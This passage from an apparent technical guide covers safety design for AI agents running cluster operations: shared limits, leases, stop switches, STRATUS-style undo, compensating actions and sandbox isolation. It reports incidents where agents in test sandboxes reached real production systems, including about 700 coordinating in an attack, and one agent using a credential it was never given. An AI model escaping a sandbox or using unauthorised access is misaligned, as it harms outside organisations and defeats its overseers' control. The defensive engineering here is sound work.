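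When Proximo was presented in a forum post in June 2026, it had 145 tools and no known users, and many of its tests ran against simulated responses. The project's OpenSSF self-certification, *Proximo*, listed 365 tools by July and no bug reports from outsiders. With so little known use, the lack of reports is weak evidence of reliability.

### Limits for several agents at once

**Retries and spending.** Limits set separately for each agent can add up or multiply. If a supervisor tries a task three times, the specialist tries each command three times, and the command-line tool sends each request three times, one failing operation can produce 27 requests. Ten agents with a budget of $50 each can spend $500. The harness should therefore count attempts and costs for the whole task and stop every agent at the shared limit. Such a limit could have ended the security-review loop in the Proxmox trial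 after two or three rounds. It would not stop a single destructive request, so deletions need a separate, much lower limit.

**One agent per resource.** The harness can require an agent to hold a lease, a lock that expires, before it changes a resource. The expiry prevents a crashed agent from blocking the others forever, but a slow agent can lose its lease before it acts. If agent A gets a 60-second lease on the checkout deployment and its model reasons for 90 seconds, agent B can take the next lease and make a change before A sends its outdated command. To prevent this, the harness numbers the leases, and the program that carries out the changes rejects any command with a lower number than the latest lease. Leases don't prevent conflicts like the canary case, where the two agents changed different deployments.

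**A stop for all agents.** The surest way to stop all agents is to remove their accounts' write permissions at the cluster and the cloud provider, from an account that no agent can use. The cluster then rejects their next change, even if it comes from a forgotten script. Shutting down the harness is less reliable because scripts on other machines may keep running. Messaging every agent to stop is the least reliable method because agents can ignore the message, and an agent in the middle of a long script may not read it for minutes.

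Even this doesn't stop a rollout or deletion that the agents have already requested, because Kubernetes controllers carry it out under their own accounts. A sudden stop can also leave a change half done, with the old machine gone and its replacement not yet created. Operators therefore need to pause running rollouts separately and check what the agents left unfinished.

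## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping the agents leaves the cluster in whatever state they had reached, which may be worse than the fault they were trying to fix. An undo returns each changed resource to its recorded earlier state, so a person or another agent can start again from a known point.

STRATUS, the research system that lets only one agent change the cluster at a time, treats each repair attempt as one unit. It measures whether the attempt left the cluster worse off and, if so, reverses the whole attempt before trying another. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) call this safety rule transactional no-regression in *STRATUS*.

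### How STRATUS decides what to keep

STRATUS has four agents. A detection agent looks for failures, and a diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. Both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans the repair and runs the commands, and an undo agent reverses them if the repair makes things worse. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next, so the two agents with write access never work at the same time.

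Whether STRATUS keeps a repair depends on a severity score. For a state *s* of the cluster, the score is:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ · alerts + *w*₂ · service violations + *w*₃ · unhealthy nodes

A service violation breaks a promise to users, such as a maximum response time, and a node is one machine in the cluster. The weights can be any positive numbers. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, a cluster with four alerts, one violation and two unhealthy nodes scores 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. A complete outage scores infinity.

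Each repair attempt is a transaction with three steps:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state as a checkpoint.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, one after another.
3. It compares the new score with the score at the checkpoint. If the score has not risen, STRATUS keeps the changes. If the score has risen, or the whole system is down, the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with several repairs, including these two:

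| Repair attempt | Score before, during and after | Decision | Score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Deploy an image that turns out to be bad | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

To move the work, the agent closes the machine to new pods, evicts the pods already on it and starts more copies elsewhere. The score rises to 18 during the move, presumably because the cluster is short of capacity, and then falls to 9. A rule that checked the score after every command would have reversed this useful repair halfway through. In the other case, the agent stops all copies of a service, replaces the image with a bad one and starts three new copies. The score has doubled by the end, so the undo agent restores the old image.

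### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the agents' repairs never leave the cluster with a higher score than it had when STRATUS detected the failure. It rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the cluster.
- **Faithful undo.** An undo restores the checkpoint exactly.
- **Bounded length.** Every transaction ends after a limited number of commands.

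Let *b* be the score when STRATUS detects the failure. The proof shows by induction that the score is at most *b* whenever no transaction is under way. This is true at the start, when the score equals *b*. Suppose it is true at some later point. If an agent then only reads, nothing changes. If a transaction runs and STRATUS keeps it, the new score is no higher than the one before. If STRATUS reverses the transaction, the earlier state returns. The claim therefore stays true however many transactions follow.

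The limit also tightens as the repair progresses. If one attempt lowers the score from 12 to 9, STRATUS would reverse a later attempt that ended at 10. But the rule doesn't guarantee progress, because STRATUS also keeps changes that leave the score the same, so Chen and colleagues claim more than they prove when they write that the agent "keeps improving" the system.

Users still experience the states scored 18 and 30, because the guarantee covers only the states between transactions. The scores inside a transaction, which Chen and colleagues call hidden, are hidden only from the other agents. While the agent is replacing the image, the service has no running copies. If five attempts fail and each makes the service worse for two minutes, users have ten more minutes of trouble, even though the score between attempts is always 15. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of the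 AIOpsLab repair problems.

The limit of 20 commands restricts the number of changes, but not how much harm one change can do or how long that harm lasts. Chen and colleagues chose this limit after finding that steps beyond about the 15th brought little improvement.

The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system's state. On a live cluster, a surge in traffic during a good repair can raise the score, and STRATUS will then undo the repair. A drop in traffic can make a bad repair look successful. The undo agent also needs a working cluster to send its commands to, which it may not have after a complete outage.

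### The undo stack

Before each change, STRATUS saves the current state of the affected object on a stack, a list from which a program removes the newest entry first. Suppose the agent raises the checkout service from three copies to five and then sets it to zero. The stack now holds "three copies" with "five copies" on top. The undo agent restores five copies and then three, the original number. If it restored the oldest entry first, it would finish with five.

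The undo agent works through the stack without making judgements, restoring only the objects that the mitigation agent changed. This suits Kubernetes well because the undo agent can write the old declaration back and let the controllers make the cluster match it.

Even an exact copy of the declaration doesn't always bring everything back. If the agent deletes a pod, Kubernetes can start another from the same declaration, but the new pod won't have the old one's memory or local logs.

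An undo system also can't reverse changes it hasn't recorded. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose undo log covers only the file operations the agent performs with its own tools. A script the agent starts could delete a file without leaving an entry in the log. OpenDev therefore also takes a snapshot of the project's files at every step that changes them. A snapshot of a whole cluster, with its databases, would usually take much longer.

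An undo can also erase changes that other people made during the agent's attempt. If an engineer raises the checkout service from five copies to ten in that time, restoring the original three erases the engineer's change too. STRATUS's lock doesn't prevent this because it blocks only STRATUS's own agents. *ACRFence* (2026) says users of Cursor have reported undos that reversed the work of unrelated agents. A version check before the undo would prevent this, but a person would then have to reconcile the two changes.

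### Results with 2024 models

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, mostly with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. STRATUS did best, followed by the agent that comes with AIOpsLab.

| System, with GPT-4o | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 (46.2%) | 223 s | $0.21 |
| STRATUS | 9 (69.2%) | 812 s | $0.88 |
| STRATUS without retries | 2 (15.4%) | 73 s | $0.16 |
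| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 s | $0.93 |

Without retries, STRATUS did much worse than AIOpsLab's agent, so its lead came from retrying. Retrying from the state a failed attempt left behind solved only one additional problem, while retrying from the restored state solved seven. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system progressively harder to fix.

STRATUS took more than three times as long as AIOpsLab's agent and cost about four times as much. A dollar is a small price for a repair, but a slower repair can prolong an outage. Six of the nine successful repairs took less than four minutes, while the four failures took between 22 and 35 minutes. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS solved only three problems and took almost an hour on average.

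One problem accounts for more than half the total cost of the GPT-4o runs. The databases could not start because their storage class was missing, the same fault that AOI repaired. In its first attempt, the mitigation agent created a storage class meant for Amazon's disks, and the databases still could not get storage. The agent submitted its work twice anyway, and a check found that every test request was still failing. The agent ended the attempt with a list of advice, such as checking the firewall. STRATUS eventually solved the problem, after 152 steps, 14 minutes and $6.70.

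The large difference is less certain than it looks, because there were only 13 problems and each one is worth almost eight percentage points. The 69.2% is also the best result from five temperature settings, and the other four gave between 33% and 56%. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of temperature zero to its deterministic output, but a model can give different answers even at that setting.

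STRATUS solved nine of the 18 repair problems in ITBench whether or not it could use undo, largely because a restart was enough to clear the fault in eight of the 18. Many of the agent's mistakes, such as a made-up image name, were also easy to notice and correct on the next attempt. Undo matters most when a failed attempt leaves damage that the next one can't easily repair.

### Later tests with newer models

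*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems, three times each. It also tested Claude Code with the same model. Half of the runs included noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashed and recovered.

| Repairs solved with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 78.5% | 61.1% |
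| Claude Code | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Without noise, STRATUS solved 83.3% of the problems that came from AIOpsLab and ITBench. The newer model is the most likely reason for the improvement since 2025, although the mix of problems also differs.

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's lead in the tests without noise. But the lead is only three points, and they did not test a version without undo. Several of the researchers had also worked on STRATUS, so the study is not an independent replication. The AOI tests were independent, but they didn't include a version without undo either, so the evidence that undo itself helps still comes from tests with GPT-4o on 13 problems.

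The runs with noise suggest that undo is of little use when the agent has no time left for another attempt. After a wrong diagnosis, STRATUS made an average of 3.8 repair attempts without noise but only 1.6 with noise, when it often reached its 30-minute limit.

### What no undo can restore

STRATUS assumes that it can undo its actions faithfully, and it makes this assumption hold partly by refusing commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a namespace. This leaves some necessary work to people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to some application data and interactions with outside systems still can't be undone perfectly.

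*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context from the outside world. A harness can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions in the outside world. The paper also counts an action as irreversible if making up for it would be impractical. For example, a team may have an archive of a huge database but be unable to wait a week for the restore.

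| Action | Best available response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Set the wrong number of copies | Restore the recorded number | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Pay an outside supplier twice | Ask for a refund | Fees and delay, and the supplier may refuse |
| Send customers a false outage notice | Send a correction | Whatever readers did because of the notice |
| Put a secret key in a public log | Replace the key | Anything outsiders did with it, and any data they copied |
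| Delete a volume that has no copy | Rebuild what other records allow | The rest of the data |

Restoring an agent can even cause a second irreversible action. *ACRFence* describes an attack in which an agent transfers money to a dishonest payee, who then sends a malformed receipt that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model requests the payment again with a different reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. Jarmak's remedy of saving an ID before sending a command would help if the harness stored the ID outside the checkpoint. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect exactly once.

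This can happen without an attacker. *UndoBench* (2026) found severe duplication when a change succeeded but its confirmation was lost. Its main tests used two small Llama models and 12 groups of tasks, so they don't show how often stronger models make this mistake.

A team can decide in advance how to treat each kind of action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit permission for any action that nobody can compensate for. But a label such as "reversible" can mislead. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that it also matters what the reverse action is, who has the authority to run it, what it costs and how long it remains possible. At PocketOS, for example, only Railway could restore the surviving backup.

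Little research on agents addresses rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

### How a good score can hide a loss

A severity score can also miss a loss. Suppose the cluster with a score of 12 is short of storage, which causes one of its four alerts. One volume holds last year's invoices, and no program is using it. If an agent deletes that volume, the storage alert clears and the score falls to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11.

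The repair raised the score by one point, so it succeeded if the score is the only measure. No request fails, no node is unhealthy and no alert fires for the missing invoices, because nothing needs them until the accountants run their annual report. If the volume had no copy, the company has lost its invoices permanently.

STRATUS has a separate defence against this: it should refuse a deletion that it can't reverse. However, Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may not catch every destructive command. They also warn that without transactional no-regression, side effects that trigger no alert may go unnoticed. Such side effects may go unnoticed even with transactional no-regression, because the rule compares only scores, so it reverses a silent side effect only if the same attempt also raises the score.

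Another weakness of adding up different kinds of problems is that an improvement in one can offset harm in another. Under the weights in this example, a repair that clears three alerts but makes one more node unhealthy leaves the score unchanged. STRATUS would keep that repair, even though it might hurt customers who depend on the node.

Operators can reduce both problems by setting conditions that no repair may break, such as "every volume in the inventory still exists" or "the newest backup is less than a day old". Breaking one would count as a complete outage, however well the repair scored otherwise. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard to evaluate agents that change networks. It checks every existing service after a run, and the run counts as free of damage only if no service was damaged. Such checks protect only what somebody has listed, but an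 inventory of volumes is fairly easy to keep.

### Soft deletion and compensating actions

**Soft deletion** makes deletion reversible. When an agent asks STRATUS to delete a file, the tool can move it to a backup volume instead, and an undo moves it back. Railway's 48-hour delay works on the same principle.

The copy has to last until somebody notices the mistake. A 48-hour delay would not save the invoices, because the accountants look for them only once a year. Keeping everything for a year costs money, and privacy law may require a company to erase some data sooner. The agent also must not be allowed to empty the backup volume, or it may do so the next time storage runs short.

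**Compensating actions** help when no earlier state is available to restore. They are new actions that make up for old ones, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea in agent systems to the saga, a database pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating action. If a step fails, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent rents a machine and opens the firewall for it but then can't install the software, it closes the firewall and then gives up the machine, though the rental fee remains.

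Undo for the people who run a service has a different origin, an undoable e-mail store that Brown and Patterson built in 2003. STRATUS's undo agent draws on their work. They called the three stages of their method rewind, repair and replay. Suppose a faulty filter has been deleting good messages since Monday. The operator rewinds the store to its state on Monday, repairs the filter, and replays the deliveries and the users' own actions since then. Replaying keeps the users' work from those days, which a plain restore would lose. PocketOS had the same problem with the bookings it entered after the deletion.

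A replay can also contradict what people have already seen. A user may have read and answered a message that the corrected filter now removes. Brown and Patterson compensated for such contradictions, for example by sending the user an explanation.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to several agents. It logs every action with an identifier, a time and a status of complete or incomplete, so that it can find unfinished work after a crash. It also keeps a map of which steps depend on which. If a step fails, SAFEFLOW notifies the agents whose steps depend on it, and they roll back or make a new plan while unrelated work continues. This is more selective than STRATUS, which reverses a whole attempt. SAFEFLOW's approach works only if the map is complete, and agents often depend on things they read without anyone recording the dependency. The multi-agent tests covered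 25 simulated scenarios with two to five agents, not a live cluster.

A developer can also build the compensation into the tool so that the agent doesn't have to plan it. In one experiment, Bracciale and colleagues had an agent add, move and remove sites on an emulated network. With a plain command line, the agent failed in all six runs, each time stopping with about 85% of the connections in place. With a tool that accepted one structured request, checked the result and reversed incomplete changes, it succeeded in all six runs and used about a ninth of the tokens. The tool differed from the command line in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much the rollback contributed. Neither version damaged any other customer's service, which Bracciale and colleagues attribute to the network's strict separation of customers.

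*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) limits repair agents to seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, redirecting its traffic or returning it to an earlier version. The list excludes destructive database changes, and anything the system can't safely reverse needs special approval.

It is often best to delay messages and payments. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that holds back irreversible effects until it has checked the whole task, much as CoAgent delays them until earlier agents have finished. If the check fails, the customers never receive the false notice and nobody has to correct it. Delaying doesn't work if the agent needs an answer to continue. For example, an agent that orders a machine from an outside supplier can't install anything on it until the supplier has accepted the order.

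## Building test environments that contain mistakes

Some mistakes can't be undone, so it is better for agents to make them first in a sandbox, an environment cut off from production so that they do no harm outside it. The agents still need broad rights inside the sandbox, because testing whether an agent would delete the wrong volume requires letting it delete volumes. In *Sandboxing and AI*, akingscote (2026) calls it a paradox to restrict agents while letting them carry out many privileged actions. The usual solution is to leave agents fairly free inside the sandbox and set strict limits at its boundary.

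### From a namespace to a separate machine

| Boundary | What stays shared | What a mistake can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace in a shared cluster | API server, controllers, machines, network, cluster-wide settings | Other teams' services |
| Container on a separate host | The host's operating-system kernel, disk, memory and network | Folders that the host shares with it, other programs on the host, anything the host can contact |
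| Virtual machine | Physical hardware and usually the local network | Other virtual machines, if a shared disk fills up, and devices on the network |
| Separate cloud account | The company's login system, its bill and any links between accounts | The bill, and any account at the other end of a link |
| Physically separate machines | Only what people connect | Whatever is at the other end of the connection |

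A namespace separates names and permissions but not much else. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, all the pods in a cluster can communicate by default. Administrators can restrict this with network policies, but these have no effect if the cluster's networking plug-in doesn't support them. Storage classes belong to the whole cluster. If a test agent can delete storage classes and removes one that production uses, new production databases may fail to get storage, which is the fault that AOI and STRATUS had to repair. A quota can limit the test namespace's processing power and memory, but not its network traffic. Teams accept these risks because a shared cluster is cheaper to manage and, as Google Cloud points out, a new team doesn't have to wait for its own cluster.

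A container has its own files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host. A developer can run a small Kubernetes cluster in containers on a laptop. The cluster has its own API server, so deleting a storage class there affects nobody else. But the developer's saved logins are at risk if the container can read the folder that holds them, and a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole laptop. For untrusted code in a shared cluster, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* therefore recommends strict network policies and an extra layer around each pod, such as a very small virtual machine.

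Product descriptions can blur this difference. LambdaClass' *Tekton* describes a platform that gives each coding task its own throwaway environment with "VM isolation". But according to the technical part of the post, the platform currently uses containers, so all the tasks share one kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a crash or a bad system setting stays inside it. The network is a bigger worry, because an agent in a virtual machine on an office network can contact the same file servers and databases as any other computer there.

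A separate cloud account has its own machines, permissions and limits, and its credentials normally don't work in other accounts. But companies often link their accounts, for example to copy production data into the test account, and an agent may be able to use the link too. The separation also fails if somebody has left a production token where the agent can read it, as happened at PocketOS.

Physically separate machines share nothing with production until somebody connects them. However, the agents need a model, and commercial models run on the provider's servers, so a team has to either keep one connection open to the provider or run a smaller model locally.

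### Test environments that turned out to be open

In 2026 several organisations discovered that agents had reached real systems from test environments. The organisations were all measuring how well models can attack computers, which tests a sandbox more severely than routine operations work does.

OpenAI wrongly believed that its sandboxes had no internet access and that agents in different sandboxes could not communicate. In July the agents reached parts of OpenAI's research systems and the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes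 had exchanged messages and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and internet access, and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models reached the production systems of three organisations from test machines that were connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, had both believed the machines were offline. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and promised wider monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers.

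Meta disclosed in August that a wrong setting at Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had reached another company's systems. Meta promised a full account, and Irregular said it had no open issues and was writing a guide to containment, according to Gold (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies' systems in May, again from an Irregular test that was supposed to be offline. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google contacted the companies and worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

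The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and a few used it against real targets. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Irregular attributes the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases to the same problem in its test environment, so they are not independent. They show that one wrong setting at a supplier can affect several companies and go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but nobody found it until a review of 141,006 test runs in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. OpenAI's case is more worrying for sandbox design, because its agents got past controls that OpenAI had tested.

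An operations agent repairing a web shop has less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI also found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. But the agent at PocketOS had a routine task and the ordinary safeguards, and it still used a credential that nobody had given it.

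In Anthropic's case, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, so Claude took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. A prompt for a test cluster should therefore list the machines that the agents may access, and it shouldn't describe everything as simulated.

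### The parts of a usable test cluster

**Separate credentials.** Every account, key and token in the test cluster should be new and work only there. The easiest way to break this rule is to copy a settings file from production, because such files often contain passwords that people have forgotten are there. A person can check the rule from outside the sandbox by using each test credential to send production a harmless read request. Production should reject every request.

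The safest default is to **block every outgoing connection** and then allow the few that the test needs. In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they also tell operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently.

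Teams often leave a gap in a sandbox's isolation so that agents can install software. An agent may need a package that isn't on the machine, so the team sets up an internal store that fetches packages from the internet on request. The store connects the sandbox to the outside, and if several sandboxes use it, they are no longer fully separate from each other. Downloading the packages in advance avoids both problems, but the agents can then use only those packages.

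**Synthetic data.** Invented customers and orders can have the same structure as real ones, including the empty fields and overlong names that tend to break programs. A copy of production data would be more realistic, but every record an agent reads goes to the model's provider and into the trace. Invented companies also need internet addresses that can't belong to anyone, such as those ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve. In one of Anthropic's cases and in the Google test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website.

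**Realistic load.** In a cluster without traffic, an agent can stop the checkout service without setting off an alarm. A load generator sends requests like those of real customers, so that such an outage triggers one. A typical script simulates ten users requesting a page for ten seconds and fails if more than 5% of the requests take over half a second.

A test environment should be quick to reset, because comparing two versions of an agent is fair only if both start from the same state. A team can restore a snapshot, or delete everything and rebuild it from files. Rebuilding takes longer, but it removes anything an agent left behind, and the American agencies recommend infrastructure that operators use once and discard. Rebuilding is often the only option in a cloud account, because no single snapshot covers all the machines, networks and permissions.

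**Spending caps.** Many budget tools only send a warning, and billing figures can be hours old. A limit on the number of machines takes effect immediately. If an account can rent at most five machines at $4 an hour each, leaving them running over a 60-hour weekend costs no more than $1,200. Spending on model use needs a separate cap, such as prepaid credit.

In **fault injection**, engineers deliberately break part of the system, for instance by killing a pod or delaying its network traffic, and watch what happens. Because they know what they broke, they can check whether an agent's diagnosis is correct.

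### Fault injection by agents

Planning such experiments takes expertise, and agents can now do much of it. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, present ChaosEater, a system from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. It gives each part of the job to an agent with a fixed role:

1. ChaosEater installs the user's application on a test cluster. Agents define its normal state in measurable terms, such as "at least one web server is running", and write a small program that tests this.
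2. Other agents invent a scenario, for example a Black Friday sale, and translate it into faults. They choose from the faults offered by Chaos Mesh, an existing tool that injects faults into Kubernetes clusters.
3. Chaos Mesh runs the tests before, during and after the faults.
4. If a test fails, an agent looks for the reason, and another changes the application's configuration files. ChaosEater then repeats the experiment until every test passes.

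Kikuta and colleagues ran it five times on each of two applications, using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Each application had one known weakness.

| | Single web server (NGINX) | Online shop (Sock Shop) |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 2 | 29 |
| Weakness | The server never restarts after a failure | The front end has only one copy |
| Runs with the correct repair | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
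| Model cost per run | $0.21 | $0.84 |
| Time per run | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |

A hundred runs on the shop would cost $84, not including the cluster, and take about 42 hours if done one after another, so time is a tighter limit than money.

In the fifth run on the shop, ChaosEater changed nothing. Kikuta and colleagues count the run as valid because the application passed the tests, but passing means that the experiment missed the weakness. With only five runs, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 99%. Both weaknesses are also textbook cases that an experienced engineer would find by reading the files.

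A more basic limit is that ChaosEater decides what counts as normal, chooses the faults and writes the tests that its own repair has to pass. The tests run as ordinary programs, so their results are consistent, but nothing checks a property that the agents left out at the start. Two engineers and three language models rated every phase positively, but they reviewed only one run per application. Kikuta and colleagues restrict ChaosEater to development environments for security reasons.

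ChaosEater improves the application and doesn't test other agents, but a team could use the first half of its procedure to set problems for operations agents. The team would have to hide the experiments from those agents, because Chaos Mesh stores them as objects in the cluster, and an agent with permission to read everything can look up which fault is active.

### A design for two spare machines

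Two old desktop computers or mini-PCs are enough for a small test environment. The first, called the gateway, runs the harness and has the only internet connection. The second, called the lab, holds everything the agents may break and needs at least 16 GB of memory.

**Install.** The lab gets Proxmox and four virtual machines. Three of them form a cluster with k3s, a compact version of Kubernetes. The fourth is a workbench with kubectl and other tools, where all the agents' commands run. The cluster needs a sample application (such as Sock Shop), a load generator, monitoring and Chaos Mesh, with every image downloaded in advance. The gateway gets Linux, the harness, storage for traces and a filter that allows outgoing connections only to the model's provider.

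The harness sends each command to Proxmox, which runs it on the workbench and returns the output. The harness's Proxmox token gives it access only to the workbench. The token stays on the gateway, where the agents have no tool that could read it. The account for starting Chaos Mesh experiments stays there too.

**Disconnect.**

1. Unplug the lab from the home router and run a cable from it to a second network port on the gateway. Switch off the lab's Wi-Fi in its firmware settings.
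2. Attach the four virtual machines to a virtual network that has no link to the lab's physical port and on which Proxmox itself has no address. They can then contact only each other.
3. On the gateway, switch off forwarding between the two ports and refuse all connections that start from the lab.
4. Remove shared folders and personal files from both machines.
5. In the settings for the model, switch off web search and any tool that runs code on the provider's servers. The gateway's filter can't stop these, because they never pass through the reader's network.

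The gateway is the weakest part of this design because it is online and a bug in the harness could run a command there. It should hold nothing of value except the key for the model, with a small prepaid balance. To avoid any connection, a reader can run an open model on the gateway and unplug it from the internet, but a mini-PC can run only small models, which will make different mistakes from the models a company would use.

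**Reset.** Before the first run, the operator should shut down all four virtual machines and take a snapshot of each. After a run, the operator should stop the harness, copy the logs to the gateway, shut the machines down and return all four to their snapshots. Restoring only one could leave the cluster's records in conflict with its disks. The gateway should also hold a copy of the snapshots, because a broken disk in the lab would destroy the originals along with the machines. If anything suggests that an agent reached Proxmox itself, the operator should reinstall the lab from a USB stick.

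**Verify.** A person should run these checks before any agent starts, using the same route into the workbench as the harness:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| From the workbench, contact another virtual machine | Works |
| From the workbench, open a website by name and then by numeric address, with both versions of the internet protocol | Fails every time |
| From the workbench, contact the gateway, the Proxmox management page and the home router | Fails every time |
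| Repeat the failed attempts from inside a pod | Fails every time |
| From the gateway, contact the model's provider and then any other site | Works, then fails |
| Search the workbench for keys and passwords | Finds only test credentials |
| Start a harmless endless script, then cut the power to the virtual machines | The script stops, and the trace shows who started it |

The checks that should succeed matter as much as the ones that should fail. If the workbench can't contact even its neighbours, its network may be broken, and the failed attempts don't prove that outside access is blocked. The numeric address is needed because a missing name lookup can stop a website from opening by name even when the connection is open.

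These checks cover only the routes that somebody thought of, so the gateway should also log any attempt to open a connection from the lab and stop the run. The American agencies also suggest canaries, which here means decoys that reveal an intruder. A reader could put a fake password file on the gateway and set an alarm for any program that opens it.

Most of the checks fit into a short script that can run after every reset. A single check on the first day would miss a cable that somebody plugs in later to download an update.

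## What people learn in a test environment, and what does not carry over

Mistakes are easy to undo in a lab that resets in minutes, but that helps only if people learn from them. For decades, psychologists have studied whether they do, mostly with people learning to use software.

### Whether freedom to make mistakes helps

In error management training, learners explore a task with little step-by-step guidance, and the trainer tells them in advance that errors are useful. In error avoidance training, learners follow a correct procedure and make few errors. *Error management for musicians* lists typical error management instructions, such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" It also says these instructions may work because learners stay calmer after an error and think about its cause before trying something else.

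In *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), Keith and Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The training improved performance by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, enough to put the average learner ahead of about 67% of the comparison group. The benefit appeared after the training rather than during it, and was largest (0.80 standard deviations) on tasks that differed in structure from the ones people had practised. This is encouraging for operations work, where the next serious incident may look unlike any earlier one.

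A later randomised trial, *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, tested the method on people learning to read CT scans. On unfamiliar cases, learners scored 60.6% after a difficult version of the training, 45.2% after an easy version and 40.9% after error avoidance training. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. Apparently, learners needed difficult practice as well as permission to make errors. Supervisors would probably learn little in a lab where the agents repair everything at the first attempt.

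The instruction "There is always a way out of an error situation!" is standard in this kind of training, but it is dangerous on live infrastructure. It is true in a lab with snapshots and false after someone deletes the only copy of a volume. People who train this way have to learn separately which mistakes can't be undone.

### Rehearsed outages

Reliability engineers do something similar in game days, when a team causes an outage on purpose and responds as if it were real. Amazon ran such exercises in the early 2000s, and Netflix later wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen machines in production. Google's engineers also role-play past outages, with one person describing the symptoms and another explaining what they would check.

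A typical exercise starts with a written prediction, such as "customers will notice nothing if one database copy fails". The team agrees on a limit at which it will stop, injects the fault and lets the engineer on duty respond without knowing what the fault is. Afterwards the team compares the result with the prediction. Such an exercise can reveal problems that a lab built from scratch would not contain, such as an alarm that goes to a former employee or repair instructions that describe last year's system.

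The evidence for game days comes mostly from engineers' own accounts rather than controlled trials. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) also note in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* that Chaos Mesh and similar tools test whether a system withstands a fault, while measuring how an agent responds has been a separate field.

Neither the training studies nor the outage exercises tested people who supervise AI agents. Trainees see the consequences of their own errors, whereas a supervisor has to notice an agent's errors, often in a log and sometimes within seconds. Two exercises would come closer to that job. A colleague can slip a dangerous request into the lab's approval queue and record whether the approver rejects it. The team can also measure the time from the first alarm until the cluster blocks the agents' next change. No one knows whether such exercises reduce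 losses.

### Seven agents on a home cluster

*I Ran 7 Autonomous AI Agents on My Homelab Proxmox Cluster* describes what Vik learned from running a small multi-agent system for about a month. His cluster has three machines. Each agent starts on a schedule, follows a plain-text checklist, records its results and stops. One agent checks the health of every machine every three hours. The others handle code repositories, metrics, email, product pages, draft posts and a job search.

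The health agent worked well from the start. On its first run it reported a stopped container that nobody had mentioned to it. Vik then ran into three problems:

| Problem | What happened | Vik's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stale memory | An agent skipped today's disk check because it had checked yesterday, or continued a task that someone had already finished | Start each run with an empty conversation and keep the state in files |
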